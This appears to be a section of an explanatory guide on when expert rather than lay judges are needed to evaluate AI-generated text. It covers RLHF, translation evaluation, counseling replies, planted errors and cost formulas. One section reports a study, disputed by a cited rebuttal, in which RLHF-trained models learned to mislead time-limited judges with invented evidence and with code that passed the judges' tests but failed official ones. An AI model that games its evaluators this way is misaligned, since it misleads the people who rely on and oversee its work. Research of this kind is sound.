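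One of the prompts asked how "actor-critic" methods improve on REINFORCE, an older technique for training a program by trial and error. Both models opened with an overview, listed the differences and finished with a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly right, while the imitation model's was wrong throughout but sounded just as authoritative. One of its errors was that standard REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when the method has no critic. A crowdworker who had never heard of either technique could compare only how the answers were presented.

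The crowdworkers' ratings partly reflected a real improvement, since the original models often ignored instructions and the imitation models stayed on task. The prompts also differed from the tests, and for some of them, such as a request for a polite email, ChatGPT's manner may be most of what a user wants. Gudibande and colleagues had also removed programming prompts because crowdworkers could not reliably review the answers, so the comparison left out a subject where the imitation models were weak. The 70% figure measures how lay readers judged answers to the remaining prompts, and it was a mistake to treat such figures as evidence of equal knowledge.

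### Training on human approval

Developers also use human verdicts to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people rate or compare a model's answers. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict people's verdicts, and then adjusts the first model so that its answers earn high predicted ratings. If the judges give credit for a confident tone, the training rewards it, whether or not the answers become more accurate. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it.

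Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In a reading task, a model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. In a programming task, it had to solve a problem in Python. The researchers knew which outputs were correct because people working without a time limit had determined the right answers and written tests for the programs.

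The judges were more skilled than typical crowdworkers. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, and paid them twice as much for a correct verdict as for a wrong one. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs, which they could run and test. But the readers had only three minutes for a passage of several thousand words, and the programmers had ten minutes for each program.

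Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, using a different reward model for each. One reward model was based on general preferences that users had recorded on Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots, and the other on verdicts on this task. The table shows the change in how often judges approved an output, and how often they approved wrong outputs.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
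|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, verdicts on the task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training hardly changed how often the models were correct. It mostly reduced the mistakes that judges could easily notice. Before training, the reading model sometimes started by arguing for one answer and ended by arguing for the other. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent, and it supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own simple tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 27% of the official ones. The earlier model's program passed 58% of the official tests, and the judge could easily find its error.

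Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute these numbers in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may account for much of the result. They think the bugs made the training unrealistic and left the models too many ways to earn a high reward without doing the task. After correcting one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim. They still accept the general argument that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people.

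The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what ordinary RLHF does. But Chandna and colleagues' criticism concerns the models' training more than people's ability to spot the errors. Even if the training was flawed, experienced readers with the passage in front of them and three minutes to judge approved about two thirds of the wrong answers when the arguments were consistent. Regardless of this dispute, high ratings from lay judges in a published evaluation are weak evidence that a model's answers are right if its developer trained it to please similar judges.

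### The claim of parity in machine translation

Researchers have documented these problems most thoroughly in translation, where professional translators can check the output against a source text. Much of the evidence comes from WMT, an annual competition in which research groups submit translation systems and the organizers rank them.

The competition's organizers have changed how translations are judged several times. In 2006, participants used five-point scales to rate fluency and adequacy (how much of the source's content the translation kept). From 2008 to 2016, they ranked translations against each other. In 2017, the organizers switched to scores from 0 to 100 that focused on adequacy, partly because an analysis had found that fluency and adequacy scores were highly correlated. For budget reasons, most of the judges were researchers or crowdworkers.

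In 2018 a team at Microsoft claimed that its system had reached parity with human translators on Chinese news translated into English. Two other groups, one led by Samuel Läubli and the other by Antonio Toral, re-examined the claim the same year and found that professional translators could still tell human translations from machine ones in a properly conducted evaluation. One common weakness of evaluations at the time was that judges saw isolated sentences. If a system translates a company's name differently in two sentences, each sentence may look perfect, but a reader of the whole article will think there are two companies. Another weakness was that some of the "original" texts were themselves translations, which tend to differ from text first written in that language.

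In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) then ran a much larger study with the systems from WMT 2020. They used 1,418 segments, each one or more sentences long, from 130 documents for English to German, and 2,000 segments from 155 documents for Chinese to English. Every document had ten translations, including three by humans for German and two for English. The judges did not know which translations were human.

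For each language pair, six professional translators marked errors in the translations, and three of them read each segment in the context of the full document. A major error added 5 points to a segment's score, a minor error 1 point and a minor punctuation error 0.1, so lower scores are better. A missing comma could count as a major error if it changed the meaning, as in "Let's eat grandma". A segment too garbled to analyze scored 25. A segment with one major mistranslation and two minor awkward phrases would score 7.

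Freitag and colleagues also had crowdworkers and a different group of translators rate the same texts on a scale from 0 to 6, so the effect of the judges can be separated from that of the format. The table shows where each human translation ranked among the ten. One of the Chinese-to-English human translations had no WMT rating, so that ranking has only nine entries, and the other human translation came last.

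| Human translation | Original WMT ratings | Crowdworkers, 0–6 scale | Translators, 0–6 scale | Translators, error marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, B | 1st | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| English to German, A | 4th | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd |
| English to German, P | 10th | 5th | 3rd | 3rd |
| Chinese to English, A | not rated | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| Chinese to English, B | 9th of 9 | 7th | 2nd | 2nd |

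Translators ranked every human translation above every machine translation, whether they used the scale or marked errors, but crowdworkers using the same scale did not. The choice of judges therefore mattered even when the format stayed the same, although some of the difference may be noise, since each Chinese segment had three ratings from translators but only one from a crowdworker. The translators' ratings on the scale cost about as much as the crowdworkers'.

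Marking errors cost three times as much as rating on a scale, but it showed a wider gap between human and machine translations. For German, the human translations received penalty scores between 0.75 and 1.41, while the best machine received 2.02. For English, the human scores were 3.43 and 3.62, against 5.03 for the best machine. The translators also agreed more closely on errors than on scale ratings. Freitag and colleagues chose the penalty for each kind of error partly to reproduce the ranking from the scale, so the near-perfect match between the two methods' rankings is weaker evidence that the methods agree.

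Translation P shows how a judge can penalize good work. Linguists had produced it by paraphrasing an existing translation as heavily as they could, so it was correct but far from literal. The WMT judges for German, a mix of researchers and translators, ranked it last. Freitag and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers favor literal translations because these are easier to rate. Translators who marked errors had to identify specific mistakes, so they had no reason to mark a phrase that was free but accurate.

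The types of error help to explain why the Chinese results misled people. The machines produced English almost as natural as the human translators' but were more likely to get the meaning wrong. They lost an average of 0.59 points per segment for fluency, compared with 0.54 for the humans, and 3.75 for accuracy, compared with 2.44. The WMT crowdworkers compared each output with an English reference text and did not consult the Chinese. Their ranking of the systems was negatively correlated with the ranking from error marking, so a group relying on the official scores could easily have chosen one of the weaker systems. DiDi NLP, for example, ranked second in the WMT ratings but ninth of ten when translators marked the errors.

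These systems date from 2020 and predate today's large language models, so the study can't show whether translators would still prefer human work. Freitag and colleagues thought professional translators' ratings on a scale would be enough for a competition like WMT, but that error marking would become necessary as systems approached human quality. WMT's main translation task adopted a lighter form of error marking in 2024. Judges mark the major and minor errors in a segment without sorting them into types, and give the segment a score from 0 to 100.

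### When lay readers are the right judges

Some questions are about whether a text suits its readers. Wu and Aji give the example of an explanation of black holes for an eight-year-old, which can be accurate but too complicated to help. An astrophysicist can check the physics but is poorly suited to judge what would confuse a child. Experts already know the material, so they may fill in missing steps without noticing.

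Testing people on a text is a direct way to find out whether they understand it. Translation researchers have asked readers to answer comprehension questions about a machine's output, or to fill gaps in a human translation using the machine's version as a hint. These tests can identify readers who misunderstood a text they thought was clear, but they can't detect false statements that readers understood correctly.

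Lay readers can also correct assumptions about what makes a text easy to read. In Gienapp and colleagues' study, a standard readability formula put the freelancers' answers at a high school level and GPT-4o's at a university level, yet readers generally found GPT-4o's easier to follow. They also found bulleted lists easier to follow than essays, whether a person or a model had written them. For a company deciding how to lay out its search results, these judgments are more relevant than an editor's opinion of good prose.

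Fiction is a harder case because readers can want several things from it. In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) relied on experts to assess creativity. Eight people with a background in creative writing, including published novelists, university teachers and screenwriters, helped design 14 yes-or-no tests of originality and other aspects of a story. Ten other experts then applied the tests to 48 stories averaging 1,400 words, with three experts assessing each story. Professional authors wrote 12 of the stories, and ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 wrote 12 each.

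The professionals' stories passed 84.7% of the tests on average, compared with 9% for ChatGPT's and 30% for Claude's. The experts agreed moderately on individual tests, with a kappa of 0.41, and more closely on how many tests a story passed, with a correlation of 0.69. The models are now obsolete, so the pass rates are mainly of historical interest, but the agreement still matters because it shows that people trained in writing can apply shared standards to something as subjective as creativity.

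Chakrabarty and colleagues had no lay readers judge the stories, so their results don't show what the public would have enjoyed. Readers might love a predictable thriller that fails most tests of originality. Karpinska and colleagues compared crowdworkers with teachers more directly, though only on 150-word fragments. Rating the stories side by side, crowdworkers gave the human ones an average of 3.48 for likability and GPT-2's 2.99, while teachers gave them 3.69 and 2.96. The two groups differed more on relevance, where teachers scored GPT-2 lower than crowdworkers did.

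The teachers agreed with each other about likability no more than chance would predict, and the crowdworkers did little better. Two readers can disagree about whether they enjoyed a story without either being wrong. The same result would be alarming for factual accuracy, because at least some of the judges would have to be wrong. Three judges are too few to measure a taste that varies this much, and more training would not make them better judges of their own enjoyment. A publisher who wants to know how a story will be received needs to ask more of the people likely to read it, and to check that they actually read it.

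## Deciding when expert review is needed

An evaluator can find out whether lay judges are good enough by having them and a few experts rate the same texts, then comparing the ratings. The result holds only for that kind of text and the question the judges were asked, and a trial with last year's model may not apply to this year's.

### A trial with both kinds of judge

A random sample of about 100 texts from the systems under evaluation is usually enough to start with. At least three lay judges and three domain experts should read each text independently, with the same instructions. With only one expert, nobody can tell whether a disagreement between the expert and a lay judge reflects the lay judge's ignorance or the expert's personal opinion.

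The evaluator then compares lay-expert agreement with expert-expert agreement. If the experts have an average kappa of 0.50 with each other and 0.45 with the lay judges, replacing an expert with a lay judge would change little. If the experts' kappa with each other were 0.80, the same 0.45 would suggest that experts see something lay judges don't. If the experts' kappa with each other were only 0.10, they would have no common standard for the lay judges to meet, perhaps because the question is vague.

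Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this comparison into a statistical test. They designed it for deciding whether a language model can replace a human judge, but the arithmetic also works for a lay judge replacing an expert. The evaluator leaves out one expert and checks, for each text, whether the lay judge or the missing expert came closer to the remaining experts. Let p_L be the share of texts on which the lay judge was at least as close, and p_E the share on which the expert was. The lay judge beats that expert if

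p_L > p_E − ε

by a statistically significant margin, where ε is an allowance for the lay judge's lower cost. The evaluator repeats this for every expert, and the lay judge passes by beating at least half of them. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three human judges and 50 to 100 texts.

*LEXam* (2025), a collection of law exams for testing language models, used the test on 50 answers that three legal experts had marked. With each expert left out in turn, the model judge came closer to the other two than the left-out expert did on 36, 34 and 37 of the answers, so it passed without any allowance. But this judge combined several models, and combined marks tend to fall near other people's averages. The average of five lay judges would have the same advantage over one expert, so the comparison is fair only if the real evaluation will also use five.

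Crowdworkers often read only a few texts each, so there may be no single lay judge to compare. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method for such cases. For each text, the evaluator replaces one expert's rating with a lay rating and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha for the whole panel. By default, disagreement (1 − alpha) may rise by at most a tenth. If the experts' alpha is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so the mixed panel's alpha must stay above 0.56. The evaluator repeats this on many random resamples of the texts to check that the result isn't due to chance. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when the original judges' alpha is below 0.2.

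Both tests treat the experts' shared view as correct, so they can't reveal a fault that all the experts missed.

An evaluator choosing between systems should also check whether lay judges and experts rank them in the same order. Lay judges who are unreliable on single texts may still identify the best system on average, although in machine translation they sometimes failed to. The same check can show how much expertise a comparison needs. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) had three doctors compare ChatGPT 3.5's answers to 70 real medication questions with answers from physicians at a German hospital's drug information center. One doctor had a year of experience, another had four, and the third was a clinical pharmacologist with 23. All three preferred the physicians' answers and found factual errors more often in ChatGPT's. The most junior doctor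 would have been enough for this comparison, though perhaps not for one between two closely matched systems.

### Planting known errors

Agreement and rankings don't show how many faults the judges miss. To measure that, the evaluator can take texts that experts have checked, insert errors into some of them, and count how many the lay judges and the experts each find. The judges should also see unaltered texts, because otherwise someone who rejects everything would appear to catch every error. No judge should see both versions of the same text.

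*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), which tested models as reviewers of research manuscripts, gives useful examples of how to introduce errors into a text. One change turned a "2.25× speed-up" in an abstract into "2.5×" but left the original figure in the results section. Another made a method that had performed "comparably to prior methods" surpass them all. Other changes reversed the direction of a trend or called a result significant with a p-value of 0.08, above the usual limit of 0.05.

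A careful lay judge could find many of these errors because they contradict something else in the manuscript. The p-value error is harder to find because the reader has to know the limit. A trial that contained only contradictions would make lay judges look better than they are, so an expert also needs to plant errors that nothing else in the text contradicts, such as the claim that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin. These should resemble mistakes the systems actually make. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), domain experts reviewed a model's answers to questions about scholarly papers. They found confused technical concepts, and several worried that plausible but incorrect statements would mislead non-experts.

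Some of the planted faults should be omissions, such as a deleted warning. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from recorded conversations, points out that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reader has to notice what is missing.

A detection rate measured with only a few planted faults is very imprecise. If lay judges find 10 out of 20, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. It is worth planting at least 50 faults of each kind that matters.

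### Replies in counseling sessions

*Are Experts Needed?* (Wu, Balloccu and colleagues, 2023) compares lay judges and experts across two generations of models. The setting is motivational interviewing, a method in which a counselor helps a client find their own reasons to change a behavior such as smoking. A central technique is the reflection, a short reply that conveys how the counselor has understood the client. When a client complained that their mother had gone through their things and found their "stash", GPT-3 generated "It sounds like you're really upset with her because she invaded your privacy", while GPT-2 generated "It's a very sad thing."

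Nine experts in motivational interviewing and nine lay judges read replies to 15 conversations. One stage included 107 replies by GPT-2, and a later stage included 133 by GPT-3. Both included the same 15 replies by the real therapists. Three people from each group judged every reply without knowing who or what had written it. They decided whether it was coherent and consistent with the conversation and, if not, chose a type of error. Each group's score for a reply was the number of yes votes, from 0 to 3.

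| Measure | GPT-2 stage | GPT-3 stage |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between lay and expert scores (Spearman) | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Model's replies called coherent by lay judges | 41% | 65% |
| Model's replies called coherent by experts | 38% | 82% |
| Therapists' replies called coherent by lay judges | 84% | 60% |
| Therapists' replies called coherent by experts | 82% | 73% |
| Agreement among lay judges (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.42 | 0.23 |
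| Agreement among experts (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.44 | 0.04 |

Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two judges.

Wu and colleagues concluded that lay judges can be trusted to assess coherence, although their judgments matched the experts' less closely on GPT-3's replies. One of the paper's coauthors emphasized this drop in agreement. Reiter (2023), in *Are Experts Needed in Human Evaluation?*, argued that lay evaluation becomes less useful as models improve, because the remaining problems may be subtler or fluent text may mislead lay readers.

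### Why the correlation fell

Reiter's argument is plausible, but the fall from 0.74 to 0.44 is weak evidence for it. A correlation can fall because the texts have become closer in quality, even if the lay judges are as accurate as before. Suppose experts score four texts 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10, and a lay judge who is always one point off scores them 3, 3, 7 and 7. The correlation is 0.89. A better system's texts get 7, 8, 9 and 10 from the experts and 8, 7, 10 and 9 from the lay judge, who is still always one point off. The correlation is now 0.60. Something similar probably happened with GPT-3, since the experts accepted 82% of its replies, so their judgments varied less from one reply to the next.

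Unreliable judges also lower a correlation. A standard approximation gives the highest correlation to expect between two groups that apply exactly the same standard:

maximum correlation = √(R_L × R_E)

R_L and R_E are the reliabilities of the lay and expert scores, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for no error. The combined score of three judges with a kappa of k has a reliability of roughly 3k/(1 + 2k). In the GPT-2 stage this gives 0.68 for the lay judges and 0.70 for the experts, so the maximum correlation is about 0.69. In the GPT-3 stage the reliabilities are 0.47 and 0.11, and the maximum is about 0.23.

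The correlations that Wu and colleagues measured are higher than both maximums, so the approximation is rough. Still, disagreement among the experts is enough to explain a large fall, even if the lay judges were as good as before. The experts' kappa is low partly because they accepted almost everything. Randolph's kappa, a version that doesn't depend on how many texts the judges accept, hardly changed for the experts, falling from 0.45 to 0.42. Pairs of experts agreed on a little over 70% of replies in both stages, but they rarely agreed on which of GPT-3's replies were bad.

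The acceptance rates are more informative than the correlation. The two groups accepted similar shares of GPT-2's replies, but lay judges accepted only 65% of GPT-3's, compared with the experts' 82%. The lay judges were therefore stricter than the experts on GPT-3, the opposite of what we would expect if fluent writing had misled them. Much of the gap came from one type of error, "parroting", meaning unnatural repetition of what the client had said. Lay judges used this label 19% of the time for GPT-3's replies, and experts used it 7% of the time. Counselors often repeat a client's words on purpose, so repetition that a lay judge marks as an error may be good practice.

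BART, a third model about the same size as the version of GPT-2 in the study, often repeated the client's words. Its reply to the client with the stash was "Okay. So, it's your stuff." All three lay judges called this parroting, but all three experts accepted it. Experts accepted 77% of BART's replies and lay judges only 38%, a bigger gap than for GPT-3. The sample was small, but the results suggest that the gap depended more on how often a model repeated the client than on how advanced it was. The study is therefore better evidence that lay judges wrongly flag text when they don't know a profession's conventions than that they miss subtle faults.

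The therapists' replies also received lower ratings in the GPT-3 stage, although they were the same 15 replies. With three judges per reply, each group gave 45 verdicts per stage. The lay judges gave 11 fewer approvals than in the first stage and the experts gave four fewer, but only the lay judges' change was statistically significant. One lay judge approved a therapist's reply in the first stage and called it parroting in the second. Wu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3's fluent replies made the therapists' transcribed speech, with its pauses and repetitions, seem worse by comparison.

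This explanation is reasonable but not certain, because every judge did the GPT-2 stage first. The lay judges also waited an average of 39 days between the stages, compared with seven for the experts, so their standards had more time to drift. In either case, a new system's texts need to be judged together with human texts, rather than compared with the ratings that human texts received in an earlier session.

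### Weather forecasts

Reiter points out that lay judges and experts differed little in an earlier study of weather forecasts. In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of NLG Systems*, Belz and Reiter (2006) tested five programs that wrote wind forecasts for offshore oil rigs. An example is "SSW 16-20 backing SSE for a time", which means that a south-southwesterly wind of 16 to 20 knots will turn south-southeasterly for a while. Nine people with experience reading such forecasts and 21 without it rated the texts from 0 to 5 for readability, clarity and general appropriateness.

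The groups' average scores for the five programs correlated at 0.85, and their rankings differed only in the order of second and third place. This comparison was relatively easy because one program chose its grammar rules at random, so the quality varied widely, and all five worked from the same information. When the same researchers later compared forecasts that also differed in content, they used only experts because they were not confident that lay readers could judge accuracy.

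Averaging also hid how weakly individual lay judges agreed with the experts. A single lay judge's scores had an average correlation of only 0.50 with the experts' average, compared with 0.80 for a single expert's. The expert figure may be slightly inflated if each expert's own scores counted toward the average, but the difference is large. An evaluator could have picked the best program from the scores of 21 lay judges, but might easily have picked the wrong one from the scores of a single judge.

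The correlations from the two studies aren't directly comparable. Belz and Reiter's 0.85 was computed from averages over many forecasts, while Wu and colleagues' 0.44 was computed from individual replies, each with only three votes per group. Correlations between averages are usually higher because averaging cancels out some of the random error.

### How hidden faults change the calculation

Even though the counseling study doesn't establish it, there is a good reason to expect lay judges to become less useful. If developers remove visible faults faster than hidden ones, the faults that remain will increasingly be the kind that lay judges miss. Let v be the share of faults that are visible. A judge who catches a share d_v of the visible faults and d_h of the hidden ones catches

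d = v × d_v + (1 − v) × d_h

of all faults. The following numbers are invented. Lay judges catch 90% of visible faults and 20% of hidden ones, while experts catch 90% and 68%.

| Share of faults that are visible | Caught by lay judges | Caught by experts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 86% | 10 points |
| 50% | 55% | 79% | 24 points |
| 10% | 27% | 70% | 43 points |

The lay judges' detection rate falls from 76% to 27% although their ability hasn't changed. The experts' rate falls too, because hidden faults are harder for them to detect.

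Lay judges can also exaggerate how much a system has improved. Suppose an old model makes 100 faults in a set of texts, 80 of them visible, and a new model makes 20, two of them visible. If lay judges find 76 of the old model's faults and about five of the new one's, faults seem to have fallen by 93%, although they have actually fallen by 80%. The number of faults the judges miss falls only from 24 to about 15.

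The share of faults that lay judges catch depends on the mix of faults. If a new model made fewer hidden mistakes but repeated itself more, lay judges would catch a larger share of its faults. An evaluator can estimate the mix by having experts classify the faults in a small sample, and the detection rates by planting errors and counting how many the judges catch.

### When an expert is worth the cost

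Experts are worth hiring for a text if the loss they are expected to prevent is greater than their extra cost. Let q be the chance that a text contains a serious fault, d_E and d_L the experts' and lay judges' detection rates, L the loss if someone relies on a faulty text, and c the extra cost of having an expert review it. A lay judge leaves an expected loss of q(1 − d_L)L. An expert leaves q(1 − d_E)L and costs c more. The expert is therefore the better choice when

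q(d_E − d_L)L > c

Suppose one text in five contains a serious fault, experts catch 70% of such faults and lay judges catch 27%, and an expert costs an extra $300 per text. An expert would then catch an average of 0.2 × (0.70 − 0.27) = 0.086 more serious faults per text than a lay judge, and would be worth hiring if a missed fault would cost more than $300/0.086, or about $3,500.

The loss should include harm to everyone who will rely on the text. If a faulty leaflet causes an average of $1 of harm per copy, paying a pharmacist $300 to check it isn't worthwhile when only one copy will be printed. For a print run of 10,000, the potential loss is $10,000, well above the pharmacist's fee.

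Expert review does not always become more worthwhile as models improve. In the example of the old and new models, faults became one-fifth as common while the gap between experts and lay judges grew from 10 points to 43. If q fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the threshold would rise only slightly, from about $6,000 to $7,000. However, the loss from a missed fault may rise if people check a better model's work less carefully and use it for more important decisions.

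The formula uses the same loss, L, for visible and hidden faults. But a patient who notices two contradictory doses may call a pharmacist, while one who reads that ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin has no reason to. If the losses differ, the evaluator should calculate q(d_E − d_L)L separately for each kind of fault and add the results.

It also leaves out false alarms. If lay judges wrongly reject a share f_L of sound texts, experts wrongly reject a share f_E, and each wrong rejection wastes W dollars, the left side should also include (1 − q)(f_L − f_E)W. This term matters for texts like the counseling replies, where the lay judges were stricter than the experts.

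Experts may also cost less than an evaluator expects. Wu and colleagues paid lay judges $19.50 an hour and experts $21.60. They allowed half an hour for a batch of about ten replies, so using experts added only about $1 per batch, not counting the effort of finding them. At that price there was little financial reason to prefer lay judges. A specialist who needs a day to check one paper would cost far more.

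Lay judges can also save experts' time by reading first. Wu, Balloccu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards In-Context Non-Expert Evaluation of Reflection Generation for Counselling Conversations*, proposed having lay judges remove incoherent replies so that therapists would only have to decide which of the rest were good counseling. In their trial with six volunteers, some rejected replies for reasons the researchers had wanted to leave to the therapists, such as an "intimidating tone". In the later results, lay judges would have removed about a third of GPT-3's replies, including many that experts considered fine. Experts should therefore check a sample of the rejected texts as well as the accepted ones.

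### Signs that lay review is no longer enough

An evaluator who can't run a full trial can still look for warning signs:

- Lay judges accept nearly everything, but an expert who reads 20 of the accepted texts finds serious faults.
- Experts agree with each other much more than lay judges agree with them.
- The two groups disagree about which system is best.
- Lay judges notice planted contradictions but miss false claims and omissions.
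- Lay judges reject texts for following the normal conventions of the field.

Lay review is usually enough when:

- Most of the faults are still visible, as with very small models.
- Judges have a source document that settles the question, and enough time to use it.
- The systems differ widely in quality, and many lay judges rate each one.
- A mistake would be cheap and easy to correct.
- The question is how the text affects ordinary readers. In *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports*, physicians preferred the radiologists' original reports in 74% of comparisons but thought the simplified versions would suit patients better in 81%. Only the patients could confirm the second judgment.

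## Running an expert review

An evaluator who uses experts has to choose the right ones, tell them what to look for and combine their verdicts. Research on generated text offers some guidance, but most of the evidence comes from peer review at scientific journals and conferences, which have relied on experts for much longer.

### Choosing the experts

The claims in a text determine which experts should review it. Suppose a generated report uses hospital records to argue that ibuprofen causes less bleeding than another painkiller. The report needs both a pharmacist and an epidemiologist. The pharmacist would know whether the doses are comparable, but might not notice that doctors had given the other drug to sicker patients, which would make it look more dangerous than it is. The epidemiologist, who studies patterns of disease, would look for that problem first.

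In *Peer review*, Smith (2006) asks whether a scientist's peer is someone doing the same research, someone in the same discipline or an expert on methods. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* cites evidence that editors rate reviews more highly when the reviewer has a background in statistics or epidemiology. It also suggests that journals hire statistical editors to check every manuscript. An evaluator can similarly have one statistician read the analysis in every text and assign the rest of the reviewing by subject.

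Long reviewing experience is not enough to ensure a good review. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* cites evidence that reviewers' performance can decline with time, and reports confusion even about what counts as a randomized trial.

If the text is presented as new, at least one reviewer should be a specialist on the question. Researchers whose work it builds on may know the most, but they also have the most to defend. The form should let any reviewer answer "outside my field", because a score based on a guess looks the same as one based on judgment.

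### Who writes the criteria

Reviewers need a rubric, a written list of criteria for scoring a text. *Comparing Criteria Development Across Domain Experts, Lay Users, and Models* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) compared criteria from experts, lay people and GPT-4o. The experts were five dietitians and five mathematics teachers, and the lay people had previously consulted a dietitian or had help from a tutor. Participants read a request to a chatbot and wrote criteria for a good answer, then revised them after reading three models' answers. GPT-4o did the same.

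One request came from someone who wanted to control their blood sugar and find a healthier breakfast cereal. A dietitian specified cereals with less than 20% of the recommended daily limit for added sugar and at least 10% of the daily values for fiber and protein. A lay participant asked for foods high in fiber, and GPT-4o's criterion required only that the answer include possible substitutes. Almost any answer that named another cereal would meet that criterion, even if that cereal was sweeter.

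The lay participants thought of things the experts overlooked, such as price comparisons and, in mathematics, diagrams. The experts' criteria were more specific. Szymanski and colleagues also conclude that experts in both fields wrote more criteria than lay participants, but their own totals for mathematics after the second stage are 19 for the experts and 20 for the lay participants.

Reading the answers helped experts notice gaps. One expert, for example, added a criterion requiring a mention of allergens after reading an answer that left them out. But reading the answers also led to copying. When given an answer that recommended drinking enough water, GPT-4o and some lay participants made that advice a criterion. A rubric written this way can reward a system for whatever its answers already tend to include.

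Experts should write the criteria in two stages. They should first read only the request and list what a good answer must contain. A reviewer whose list includes drug interactions will look for a warning about warfarin even if the text never mentions the drug. The experts should then read a few outputs from every system and add whatever they missed. After that, the evaluator should stop changing the rubric and apply it to different outputs.

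In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) describe how an expert review can go wrong. One of the researchers spent 12 weeks with a university team building a chatbot to advise instructors on teaching. The team's three developers drafted criteria from online advice but found them too generic, so they held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid teaching experts.

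The experts were supposed to improve the criteria for a model judge, but they often ended up evaluating the chatbot instead. One expert wanted to see the criteria before the session, and another wanted to change the wording and immediately see how the judge's scores changed. Sending out the draft criteria a few days early would have easily met the first request.

The team later asked experts to score whole conversations. The experts had to read each one, decide which criteria applied, and give a rating and a reason, which soon proved too tedious. The developers took over the scoring, in effect becoming lay judges with a rubric, because they believed they had learned how the experts would judge. A trial like the one in the previous section could have tested that belief.

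The developers also doubted the value of criteria on which most scores were perfect. Dropping these criteria makes sense when comparing two models, but not when approving medical leaflets, because the next leaflet might fail the check for drug interactions even if every earlier one has passed.

### Blinding

When an evaluation compares systems with each other or with people, reviewers should not know who or what wrote each text, though they can know that some are generated. The evidence for this advice is indirect, since most of it comes from journals that hid the names of human authors.

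In *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review* (1990), a randomized trial with 127 manuscripts, reviews were slightly better when reviewers did not know the authors' names (3.5 out of 5, compared with 3.1). According to Smith, two larger trials found no improvement. Godlee et al. (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, also found that hiding names did not help reviewers find errors. Reviewers who did not know the names had about half the odds of recommending rejection, but this difference may have been due to chance.

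Smith also describes an experiment in which the psychologists Peters and Ceci took 12 published papers from prestigious institutions, replaced the authors and institutions with invented ones, and resubmitted the papers to the journals that had published them. Only three journals noticed. The others rejected eight of the remaining nine papers, citing poor quality. Journals turn down many good papers, so the unknown names may not explain every rejection. Blinding is still worth doing to protect against prejudice, but there is little reason to expect it to help reviewers find mistakes.

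Blinding worked for only 73% of reviewers in the 1990 trial, and generated text may be even harder to disguise from people who often use chatbots. The evaluator should give all the texts the same layout and ask reviewers at the end to guess who wrote each one. If reviewers gave lower scores to texts they believed were generated, whether or not they were, the scores partly reflect prejudice.

### Reference texts and planted errors

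A score of 4 out of 5 is hard to interpret without knowing what score good human work would get. Reviewers should therefore also rate human-written texts of the same kind and length, without knowing which texts are human-written.

Reference texts can also reveal a problem with a criterion. *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) had experts check whether summaries of biomedical articles were faithful, meaning that the article supported every statement. One model scored higher than the human-written abstracts because it copied so much. About 87% of its two-word sequences came from the article, compared with 54% for the human abstracts. Without the human abstracts for comparison, an evaluator might have taken the model's high score as a sign of skill. When the models were prevented from copying long phrases, the human abstracts scored highest.

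A few texts should contain planted errors to show how much the reviewers miss. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, a study of training for young doctors, used published articles with ten deliberate errors added to each. The researchers got permission from the articles' authors and created the errors by breaking standard guidelines for reporting medical research. An evaluator who plants errors should tell reviewers about them afterwards, so that nobody relies on an altered text.

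### Reading time

Reviewing a research paper properly can take hours. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* cites a trial in which reviewers spent an average of 109 minutes on a manuscript, or 117 if they had received training. Times varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 70 minutes. The evaluator should have two or three experts try the task without a time limit, then pay everyone by the hour rather than by the text.

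Long texts are easier to judge in pieces. Krishna and colleagues split summaries into short units, mostly clauses, and asked judges whether the source supported each one. A summary's score was the percentage of its units judged to be supported. The standard deviation between judges' scores averaged 7.8 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 14.0 when judges rated whole summaries. Averaging many small judgments would by itself produce some of this improvement.

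Judging a random half of the units in each summary produced nearly the same ranking as judging all of them, with a Kendall's tau of 0.89. Some of this agreement is expected because the full set includes the half. Half the units may be enough to compare systems, but not to approve a text for use, because a dangerous sentence could be in the other half. Weighting all units equally is also risky, because a leaflet of 20 clauses would score 95% even if the one wrong clause were about warfarin.

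### Disagreements between reviewers

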